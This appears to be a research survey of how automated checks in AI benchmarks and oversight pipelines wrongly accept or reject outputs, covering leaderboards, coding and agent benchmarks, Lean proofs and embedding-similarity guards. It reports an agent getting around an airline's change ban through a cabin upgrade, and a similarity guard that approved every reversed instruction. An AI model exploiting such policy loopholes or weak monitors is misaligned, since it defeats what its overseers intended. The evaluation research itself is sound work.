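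The scoring code closely followed the official DROP code, which had been public for a couple of years. Hugging Face estimated that a proper correction would require rerunning more than half of the examples, and removed DROP from the ranking instead.

The same ranking later misgraded answers in mathematics. Models had to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many wrote something else, and the grading program then found no answer. It also misread some answers that it did find, such as the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, which it read as 0. In *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), Hugging Face reports regrading all 3,751 models with a new library, Math-Verify. The average model was credited with 61 more correct answers out of 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The gains varied widely. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled,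 and scores for the DeepSeek models almost tripled, because those models usually put their answers in a LaTeX box that the old program could not read.

The old rule's rejections were errors because the ranking presented its scores as a measure of mathematical ability. The rule would be defensible if following a format were part of the task, as when another program has to read the answer and can't use one in the wrong format. Xin later found that the library used to repair the ranking in 2025 also rejected fractions with a full stop.

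Whether an answer fails can depend on the language it is written in. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. With a widely used scoring program, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, which suggests that it reasons less well in French.

The program deletes all commas, takes the last number after the answer marker, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any zeros at the end of a decimal. It reads an English "2,000" correctly. But if a model writes two thousand as "2.000", a convention in French and several other languages, the program reads it as 2. It also turns "2 000" into 000 and a price of "12,00" into 1200.

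Peter and colleagues wrote a more tolerant extraction rule and regraded the same responses.

| Model and language | Original rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 88.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5, Bengali | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% |

These errors are systematic and depend on the model as well as the language. Gemma, an open model from Google, often writes Bengali numerals, which the original program did not match with the digits 0 to 9. GPT-5 lost almost no points in Bengali but ten in French.

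The rest of the gap came mainly from errors in the translated questions. For example, one English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version leaves out "not". A model that answers the German question correctly is marked wrong because the reference answer comes from the English version. After Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the extraction, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French, and the scores for its best and worst languages differed by 1.6 points. They caution that their new extraction rule can still pick out the wrong number, and that anyone who uses it for another task should revise it first.

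### What happens with agents

An agent's report usually has a less fixed form than the answer to a mathematics problem. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models that steer a simulated drone and, in some missions, have to report what they see, such as the text on a sign. The team compared exact matching with an LLM judge on 150 reports that people had also checked.

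| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| LLM judge | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Exact matching rejected "solar powered" when the reference answer was "solar-powered", and "recyclables" when it was "recyclable waste". A rule that removes hyphens would fix the first case, but the second needs a list of synonyms or a model. The judge was stricter than the people in three cases, including one where it rejected "red and white antennas" for a cell tower.

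With exact matching, the measured success rate of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 34.8% to 19.1%. This drop is consistent with the recall of 0.44. Reporting missions made up 17 of the 30 tests and contributed about 27 of the 34.8 percentage points. Exact matching removed 15.7 points, leaving about 42% of that contribution. The 0.44 figure is imprecise, because three disagreements and a recall of 0.94 imply that the sample contained only about 50 correct reports. The true recall of exact matching could be anywhere from roughly 0.31 to 0.58.

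CORE-Bench, on which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, shows how easily a grading error can be confused with a change in the agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* separates two causes of the rise from 42% to 95% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5. Replacing the benchmark developers' agent software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78%. Corrections to the grading and the tasks then raised it to 95%. The developers report the effect of the corrections only with Claude Code, so it might have been smaller or larger with the old software.

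The grader allowed some tolerance. The developers had run each task three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run 19 times out of 20. The range is narrower when the three results differ less, so if a program gives the same result every time, the range shrinks to a single point and the check becomes an exact match. An agent that rounds 96.124991 to 96.12 then fails.

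Other tasks had vague instructions, and the grader rejected answers based on valid readings of them. The developers checked the model's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and accepted all eight. They also removed a ninth task, which had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online, leaving only two failures.

### Why the problem grows with capability

When CORE-Bench was built, the best agents scored around 20%, and hardly anyone noticed the grading errors. Such errors become more prominent as agents improve. If a check rejects every wrong output and 10% of correct ones, better agents will have more correct outputs rejected because they produce more of them.

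| Agent's true success rate | Measured success rate | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 99% | 89% | 91% |

The check is equally good in every row, but almost all of the weakest agent's rejected outputs are real failures, while most of the strongest agent's are correct. A person reviewing the strongest agent's rejections may start to dismiss them without reading them, and could then miss the rare real failure.

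The table assumes a constant false-rejection rate, but Huang and colleagues found a higher rate for stronger models. If an agent's true success rate rises from 80% to 90% while the check's recall falls from 0.95 to 0.84, the measured success rate falls from 76.0% to 75.6%. Anyone monitoring that score for new and possibly dangerous abilities would miss the improvement.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* recommends examining the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark by hand, since the grader is often at fault. This practice finds only false rejections. The same source also mentions that TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, once counted empty responses as successes. A reviewer could have found that error only by reading outputs that the check had accepted.

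## Do unit tests and formal proofs remove the need for interpretation?

A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. The wording of the code does not matter, so the test avoids the problems that string matching has with notation and punctuation. Comparisons of database states and machine-checked proofs have the same advantage. But someone still has to decide which results count as success, and most errors in these checks come from that decision.

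### Comparing results instead of text

In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) measured how well language models write queries for Joern, a tool that analyses source code. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, attempted 20 tasks three times each. Its query matched the reference query exactly in 26.7% of the 60 attempts and returned the right results in 43.3%. Exact matching would therefore have rejected 10 of the 26 correct queries. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks.

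Two different queries can also return the same results by chance. If a shop has never issued a refund between 900 and 1,000 dollars, a query for refunds over 900 dollars returns the same list as a query for refunds over 1,000. The lists will differ once someone issues a refund of 950. An engineer can add test data that separates the two queries, but only after thinking of the difference.

For agents that act on a database, a check can compare the final state with the one a reference solution produces. The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench works largely this way. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) added something harmless, such as an extra look-up, to the reference solution for each of 146 airline and banking tasks. The benchmark's check never rejected the result.

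Comparing the whole final state works only if a task has one right ending. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, instead uses database queries to test separate goals. For example, an agent that reallocates housing may choose a different allocation from the reference, as long as it also updates the matching handover. The developers built six candidate results for each of 12 tasks. Valid alternatives passed and inconsistent results failed, but the developers had chosen the alternatives themselves.

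### Tests that reject correct code

The SWE-bench benchmark gives an agent a problem report from an open-source project and the code as it was before the fix. It then uses hidden tests from the project to check whether the agent's patch, or proposed code change, is correct. In 2024 OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems (27.6%), all of which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 cases the tests enforced details of the implementation, and in 26 they checked for functions that the description did not mention.

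The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems are flawless, the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the total. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated between 5% and 10%.

One of the faulty problems concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The task is to make it read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developers added a function called "get_annotation", and their tests import it by name, but the name isn't in the problem description. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests can check what its code does. In effect, the tests require an exact string match on the function's name.

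Such tests can favour a model that has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which was not in the task description, and the model's reasoning included the idea that a later version of the software might have introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

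That benchmark had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers its 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspect. AI agents that could run the code then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, classing 200 (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspect task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it.

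The table lists the four main kinds of fault, with invented examples for a programmer who must add refunds to a shop's software.

| Fault | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test requires a function called "issue_refund", which the task does not name. | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The test expects an email to the customer, which nobody requested. | False rejection |
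| Low-coverage test | The test checks that a refund exists but ignores the amount. | False acceptance |
| Misleading prompt | The task asks for an amount in dollars, but the test expects cents. | False rejection |

A model can still pass a broken task. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed them because the tests were lenient, or because it guessed or remembered a hidden requirement.

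Tests written specially for a benchmark have the same problem. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents 89 command-line tasks, and its developers reviewed it extensively before release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless found 28 tasks that needed repair. In 57% of these, the instructions and the tests did not match. For example, one test required the agent to leave every byte of a database file unchanged, which the instructions did not mention. The repair kept the test and added the requirement to the instructions.

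### Tests that accept inadequate code

Audits that start from a model's failures mostly miss tests that are too lenient. Zhang and colleagues looked for such tests by writing deliberately wrong solutions and submitting them to the official checks of several benchmarks.

Each near-miss on tau2-bench removed one step from the reference solution or changed one value slightly, such as a quantity by one. The database comparison caught every near-miss on 89 of the 146 tasks. On 33 others, it accepted at least one and caught only 53% on average. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Of these tasks, 23 had no further check, so doing nothing earned full marks.

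On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Zhang and colleagues deleted one block of changes at a time from the reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks. They also found a data-processing task in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam whose check compares five totals but does not verify which customer each transaction belongs to, so a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" passes.

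Writing more tests helps, but the new tests can be wrong too. HumanEval is a collection of short programming problems, and Gupta and Joshi report that expanding its tests 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 29%. For MBPP, a similar collection, researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests but failed extended ones, and found that only about half of the programs were wrong.

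Tests written by language models tend to be too strict. Zhang and colleagues had models write checks for Terminal-Bench tasks. The checks from their own system rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, all of which had passed the official tests.

Passing every test also doesn't show that a project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter its code, would accept a patch. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. Because reviewers can be inconsistent, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted. They approved only 68% of those, and METR adjusted the agents' results for this.

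Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' success rates were 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which human contributors normally have.

Whether these are false acceptances depends on what the tests were supposed to establish. Some patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests accepted incorrect work. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and accepting those is an error only if "correct" means ready to merge.

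An earlier and much smaller review, METR's *Research Update* (2025), separates these reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two large projects. METR's staff examined 15 of the patches and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one of these lacked core functionality and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed, while the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the whole task.

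METR also looked for false rejections in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and would have accepted a patch for only one of them (3.7%). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because the two measured different things. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a working solution. METR asked whether maintainers would merge particular patches that had failed, so a working patch with poor style did not count as a false rejection. With only 27 problems, the true rate could also be as high as 19%.

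### When an agent finds another solution

In one tau2-bench task, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move to a flight two days later. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark expects the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that any passenger may pay to change cabin and that passengers in higher cabins may change their flights, so it upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

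The database comparison worked as its developers intended, because the expected refusal would have left the booking unchanged and this agent changed it. Zhang and colleagues' harmless additions could not have exposed the problem, because adding a look-up does not test whether the check accepts a different way of solving the task.

Anthropic's documents differ on whether the agent was right. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the solution as insightful and legitimate. The model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety, describes the same method as a way to reach an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. The card also notes that the agent could move the passenger back to the cheaper cabin afterwards, which would make the ban on changes almost meaningless. Elsewhere, Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a well-written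 task. By that standard, this task needs a clearer policy before any check can grade it fairly.

When Anthropic made the policy clearer, stating that the airline wanted to prevent flight changes by any route, the model stopped using the loophole. Anthropic also corrected several faults in the airline tasks and their grading.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
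| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. The corrections addressed more than the loopholes, so these figures do not isolate the loopholes' effect.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel verifies that each proof follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true. The kernel cannot check whether that statement expresses the problem someone had in mind.

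Lean's conventions make it easy to write something unintended. Among the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because the true result is negative. The statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is therefore false in Lean, though it looks obvious, because the left side equals 1 when n is 0.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (ICML 2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. Their programs searched 13 released versions of these collections, containing about 10,000 problems, and produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about risky patterns, such as division without a guarantee that the divisor is nonzero. For 398 findings, the programs produced a certificate that a computer can check, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The versions overlap, so these numbers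 do not give an error rate for any single collection.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Some are false, so no prover can solve them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 statements with proven faults. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two.

Other formal statements are too easy to prove. An early version of one problem required N to be the smallest period of a pattern, but stated this condition in a way that made it impossible to satisfy. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a prover could prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics. A formal version of Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list was weaker than he had intended, and nobody noticed until the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

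Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One collection gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2 and y = 5, but the left side of the equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula swaps x and u. A faithful translation into Lean would have preserved the mistake.

Experts can also disagree about what counts as a fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a formal statement about linear maps for omitting the textbook's condition that the space has finite dimension, which they consider necessary. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's mathematical library does, so the formal version is true and more general than the textbook's. Whether it is a faithful translation depends on whether the exercise was meant to test the general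 case.

The software around the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem in the normal way. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

People can read a single important statement closely before they trust its proof, but reading thousands takes a lot of work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore asked language models to look for mismatches between problems and their formal versions, using 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of those it reported were real, so a person would still have to review about four reports for each real mismatch.

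The same difficulty arises when a pipeline uses Lean to check ordinary answers, because something must first translate each answer into a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automates this translation and reaches 84.5% precision. The rule-based mathematics checkers that Huang and colleagues tested reached about 99%, although on different problems. When a Lean-based system accepts a wrong answer, the error is likely in the translation, because a sound kernel cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

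## What do embedding similarity and synonym matching measure?

Few pipelines translate answers into Lean. Developers who want a check to ignore differences in wording usually choose an easier method, such as comparing embeddings or looking terms up in a list of synonyms. Similarity scores mostly reflect shared words and topics, so an instruction and its opposite can score as almost identical. Synonym lists built from such scores can contain the same mistakes.

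### From two texts to one number

An embedding model, or encoder, converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that has the same length for every text. How developers train the model determines which texts get nearby vectors. As *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out, a model that places paraphrases close together may not place a question close to its correct answer, because the question and answer use different words.

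The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.

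The same cosine threshold can correspond to very different degrees of similarity in different models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared cosines with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. Pairs that people rated below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 mostly had cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but with the E5 family of models they had cosines between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore reject most of these pairs with one model but could accept many with another.

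### Why an opposite can look closer than a paraphrase

Adding "Do not" to the front of the instruction "Refund the customer if the parcel arrived damaged" reverses its meaning but keeps every word. "Give buyers their money back when goods reach them broken" means much the same as the original but shares no words with it. The Jaccard index, a common measure of shared wording, is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Compared with the original, the reversal scores 7/9, or 0.78, and the restatement scores 0.

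*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited similarity checks in software for AI agents. In its test texts, reversals had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, while full restatements had one of about 0.06. Negating a sentence adds or swaps a word or two, while restating it replaces most of its words, so a score based on wording tends to rank the reversal as the better match.

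In an example from Cao, people rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly equivalent to the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". But eight of nine embedding models placed the headline closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. Over a larger set of such paraphrases, eight models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time on average, and the best did so 84% of the time.

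### A deployed check that approved every reversal

Frias looked at several checks that compare a cosine with a constant.

| Check | Cosine threshold | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Drift guard" in one deployed agent system | 0.60 | Whether a rewritten instruction still means the same |
| Answer evaluator in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for language-model applications | 0.80 | Whether an answer is correct |
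| Redundancy filter in LangChain, a similar toolkit | 0.95 | Whether a document repeats another |
| Semantic cache | 0.80 | Whether a stored answer fits a new question |

Frias gave the drift guard 56 edits that changed the meaning of an instruction, and it approved all of them. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and its cosine similarity was 0.9608. All 56 edits scored at least 0.832, so a threshold of 0.60 could not have caught any of them.

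The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so its Youden index was 0. A higher threshold would hardly have helped, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993 and the altered ones between 0.832 and 0.9997. Frias compared thresholds by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful rewrites accepted and the share of altered ones rejected. An uninformative check scores 0.5. Even with a threshold chosen using the test data, the guard scored no more than 0.58.

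Frias used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare types of edit without choosing a threshold. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite has a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen altered text. A value of 1 means every faithful rewrite scores higher than every altered text, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every altered text scores higher than every faithful rewrite.

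| Type of edit | First set of texts | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation, such as "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Each figure is based on only a few edits. In both sets, changes to amounts and obligations were harder to detect than negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings.

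*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) found a similar weakness with numbers. It tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. For four-digit numbers, such as the amount in a 1200-dollar refund, they did no better than chance. This task is harder than noticing that two amounts differ, because it also requires knowing which number is larger. Frias's quantity edits are closer to what an oversight check has to detect.

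### Separating meaning from wording

The drift guard may have failed because its encoder doesn't register the difference between an instruction and its reversal, or because it registers the difference but gives more weight to wording. Frias built a second set of texts to test which explanation is right. Each original sentence has four variants, one for each combination of same or different meaning and similar or different wording, as in these invented variants of the refund instruction.

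| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Refund the customer if the parcel arrived broken | Give buyers their money back when goods reach them broken |
| Opposite meaning | Do not refund the customer if the parcel arrived damaged | Never give buyers their money back when goods reach them broken |

Frias tested nine configurations of seven encoders on two tasks. One was to tell whether two hypotheses differ, and the other was to tell whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Frias wrote variants for ten sentences in each task, which gave 80 pairs.

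| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Similar against different wording, with meaning held constant | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Same against opposite meaning, with wording held constant | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Restatements in different words against reversals in similar words | 0.000 in 13 of 18 cases, at most 0.040 in the rest |
| Paraphrases against reversals, both in similar words, two strongest encoders | 0.79 to 0.90 |

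Cosine similarity separated similar from different wordings almost perfectly, partly because the gap between them was so large. With a smaller gap, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

The last two rows give opposite impressions of encoders. When a test set contains only lightly edited reversals and freely worded restatements, every encoder appears to treat reversals as closer in meaning to the original. When the wording is equally close in both groups, the strongest encoders usually rank a paraphrase above a reversal. Frias was also misled for a time, and treated as a main finding that reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 comparisons. With matched wording, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

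This partly excuses the encoders' results but gives little reason to trust the checks, because people naturally make few edits when they reverse a statement and many when they restate it. A deployed check therefore receives inputs much like those in the badly built test set. The amount of shared wording probably also explains why Cao's models did so much better, at 77%. The two polar bear headlines have a Jaccard index of 0.5, far above the 0.06 for Frias's restatements.

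The drift guard's own encoder was near chance even with matched wording, at 0.535 and 0.440 on the two tasks. Frias also tried all nine configurations at five thresholds taken from existing software and vendors' advice. Across the 90 combinations of configuration, threshold and task, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700 (a Youden index of 0.40), and the median was 0.525 (a Youden index of 0.05). One difficulty was that the best thresholds for similarly worded and differently worded pairs differed by a median of 0.26.

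The audit is small, with ten pairs per task in each cell of the design, so most individual results are compatible with chance. One annotator labelled the pairs, one language model generated the texts, and nearly all the texts are short instructions about software or medicine. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The results show that this guard failed and that common thresholds can fail in the same way, but they don't measure how often similarity checks fail in general.

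### Attempted repairs

Frias tested three replacements for the drift guard on the same two sets of rewrites. In every row of the table, 0.5 is chance.

| Repair | First set of texts | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the encoder that did best in the audit | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine the cosine with the Jaccard index | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Replace the cosine with an entailment model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

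Combining the cosine with the Jaccard index was meant to correct for shared wording, and Frias had predicted that it would work. It failed on the second set because the relation between wording and meaning had changed. The faithful rewrites had a Jaccard index with the original of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A team that tested this correction only on its own texts would have deployed a check that did little better than chance.

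An entailment model seems better suited, because it processes both texts together and can classify them as contradictory, as it should with "administer the drug" and "withhold the drug". The only one Frias tested had an AUROC of 0.533 on the second set, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.71, so it might be useless or moderately useful. One model is too little evidence to reject the approach. But Frias also cites earlier research showing that the standard test collections for entailment contain so little negation that a model can score well without handling it. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an entailment model will detect reversals.

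Another approach keeps the embeddings and changes how the check compares them. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that embed both images and text, found that adding "not" shifts a text's embedding in a fairly consistent direction. The embedding therefore contains information about negation, but ordinary cosine similarity gives it little weight. Cao gives more weight to the entries of the vector that best separate paraphrases from negations. This raised the 77% figure to 82%. On a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms, where chance is 33%, it raised average accuracy from 59% to 74% after training on 200 examples of that kind. Weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy on the harder test by only about two points, so this method also loses much of its effect on unfamiliar texts.

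Developers can also train the encoder to separate reversals. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, did this with negations, changes of word order and swapped spatial relations. The quality of ordinary search results fell by 8% to 9% for three encoders and by 40% for a fourth. Ralev and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between search and separating reversals, since a single vector has to serve both. For search, the embedding of "the dog bit the man" has to be close to those of other texts about dogs and biting, which pushes it towards a sum of the sentence's words. A sum is the same in any order, so "the man bit the dog" gets nearly the same embedding.

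They recommend using embeddings to find candidates and a separate model to verify them. Their verifier compares every word or word fragment in one text with every one in the other, then feeds the resulting grid of similarities to a small neural network. It gave reversals much lower scores than plain cosine similarity did. But the test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs, so the experiment does not show whether the verifier would still work on pairs written by a different author, where Frias's repairs failed.

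### One threshold on different data

Semantic caches show how a fixed similarity threshold performs on different kinds of text. They store a language model's answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) ran caches on five query streams and allowed wrong answers on at most 0.5%, 1% or 2% of queries.

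With a threshold of 0.97, the cache answered 66% of queries in a stream of chat prompts, 23% in a stream of web searches and 0.3% in a mixed stream. Its worst error rate was about 5% of all queries, ten times the allowed rate. Raising the threshold to 0.99 halved both the worst error rate and the share of chat prompts that the cache could answer.

Cui and colleagues built a cache that continually estimates how many wrong answers it has served. It sends a random share of the questions it could have answered to the language model and compares the new answers with the stored ones. If it audits 5% of these questions and finds three wrong stored answers, it estimates that it has served 3 × 0.95/0.05 = 57 wrong answers to users. It tightens its rule for reusing answers whenever the estimated errors exceed the number allowed. It stayed within the limit on all five streams for all three permitted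 error rates, while the fixed thresholds exceeded it in at least a third of these 15 cases. The method still has to decide whether a new answer agrees with the stored one, and an error in that comparison would distort the estimate.

### Synonyms, siblings and people with the same name

Looking up a term in a synonym table is an exact check, but the table may contain terms that aren't synonyms. Developers often fill large tables by collecting terms with similar embeddings, which can include antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" and siblings (terms from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog") because they appear in much the same contexts. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, built a Turkish synonym collection from 15 million terms and found that even a high similarity threshold lets in both antonyms and siblings.

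They therefore trained a classifier to tell synonyms, antonyms and siblings apart. Its precision was 0.91 for antonyms and 0.93 for siblings but only 0.76 for synonyms, so about a quarter of the pairs it classified as synonyms were something else. The finished collection may be cleaner, because later steps remove uncertain pairs. However, a language model wrote 98% of the labels, so these figures partly measure agreement with that model.

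Similarity is not transitive, so correct synonym pairs can combine into a wrong group. In Turkish, "sıcak" (hot) is close to "acı", which means both "spicy" and "pain". "Acı" is linked to sadness, and sadness to depression, so a program that merged all connected words would treat "hot" and "depression" as synonyms. Tosun and colleagues add a term to a group only if it is a synonym of more than 51% of the members.

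Names of people and companies cause similar errors. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) published 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and other public registers in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, most of them labelled by professional analysts. They tested a matching program that combines 18 features, such as the similarity of names and dates. It found 99.4% of the true matches, but only 84.5% of the pairs it matched were true matches. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it wrongly matched about 61% of the pairs that belonged to different entities. These pairs were difficult because an earlier step had removed records with nothing in common. In one pair, the program gave a match score of 0.98 to two men named Khalid Mehmood, who appear on the same Pakistani list with different fathers and identity numbers.

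Other matching programs miss true matches. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) created 1,200 fictional bank customers from real sanctions entries, with names written as they might appear in Turkey. A program that compared spellings found every customer whose name matched the list exactly, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Adding embeddings raised this to 74%, and raised the rate for Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names from 90.5% to 96%.

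### Mapping terms to a fixed vocabulary

Medicine has official vocabularies that give each condition a code, so a pipeline can convert free text to codes and compare those exactly. Choosing the code is the difficult step. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) tested this step on 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions from real searches. They scored each method with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect.

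| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Take the code of the closest embedding | 0.804 |
| Best language model, choosing from a list of the closest embeddings | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o without the list | 0.427 |

Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to correct from the text alone. "Chest pain" has four codes, for pain related to the heart, the muscles, breathing or an unspecified cause, and the words do not show which one a doctor meant.

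Many coding errors are near misses. *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations* reports on a competition to code physical findings and analyzes 105 errors by the best system. In 45 of them, the system found the right passage but assigned the wrong term. The most frequent error overall, with 21 cases, was choosing a broader term than the clinicians had. A broader term may be good enough for counting patients, but in an oversight pipeline it can make two different findings look the same.

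The grading of these systems is also a strict check that wrongly rejects some answers. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* counts 364 of 477 code mappings as errors. Most were omissions, but 62 used a different coding system from the reference, and many of those were well-formed codes in their own system. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents using systematized nomenclature of medicine* describes a stroke scale that has two entries in the official vocabulary. The reference could contain only one, so the grader marked the other as wrong.

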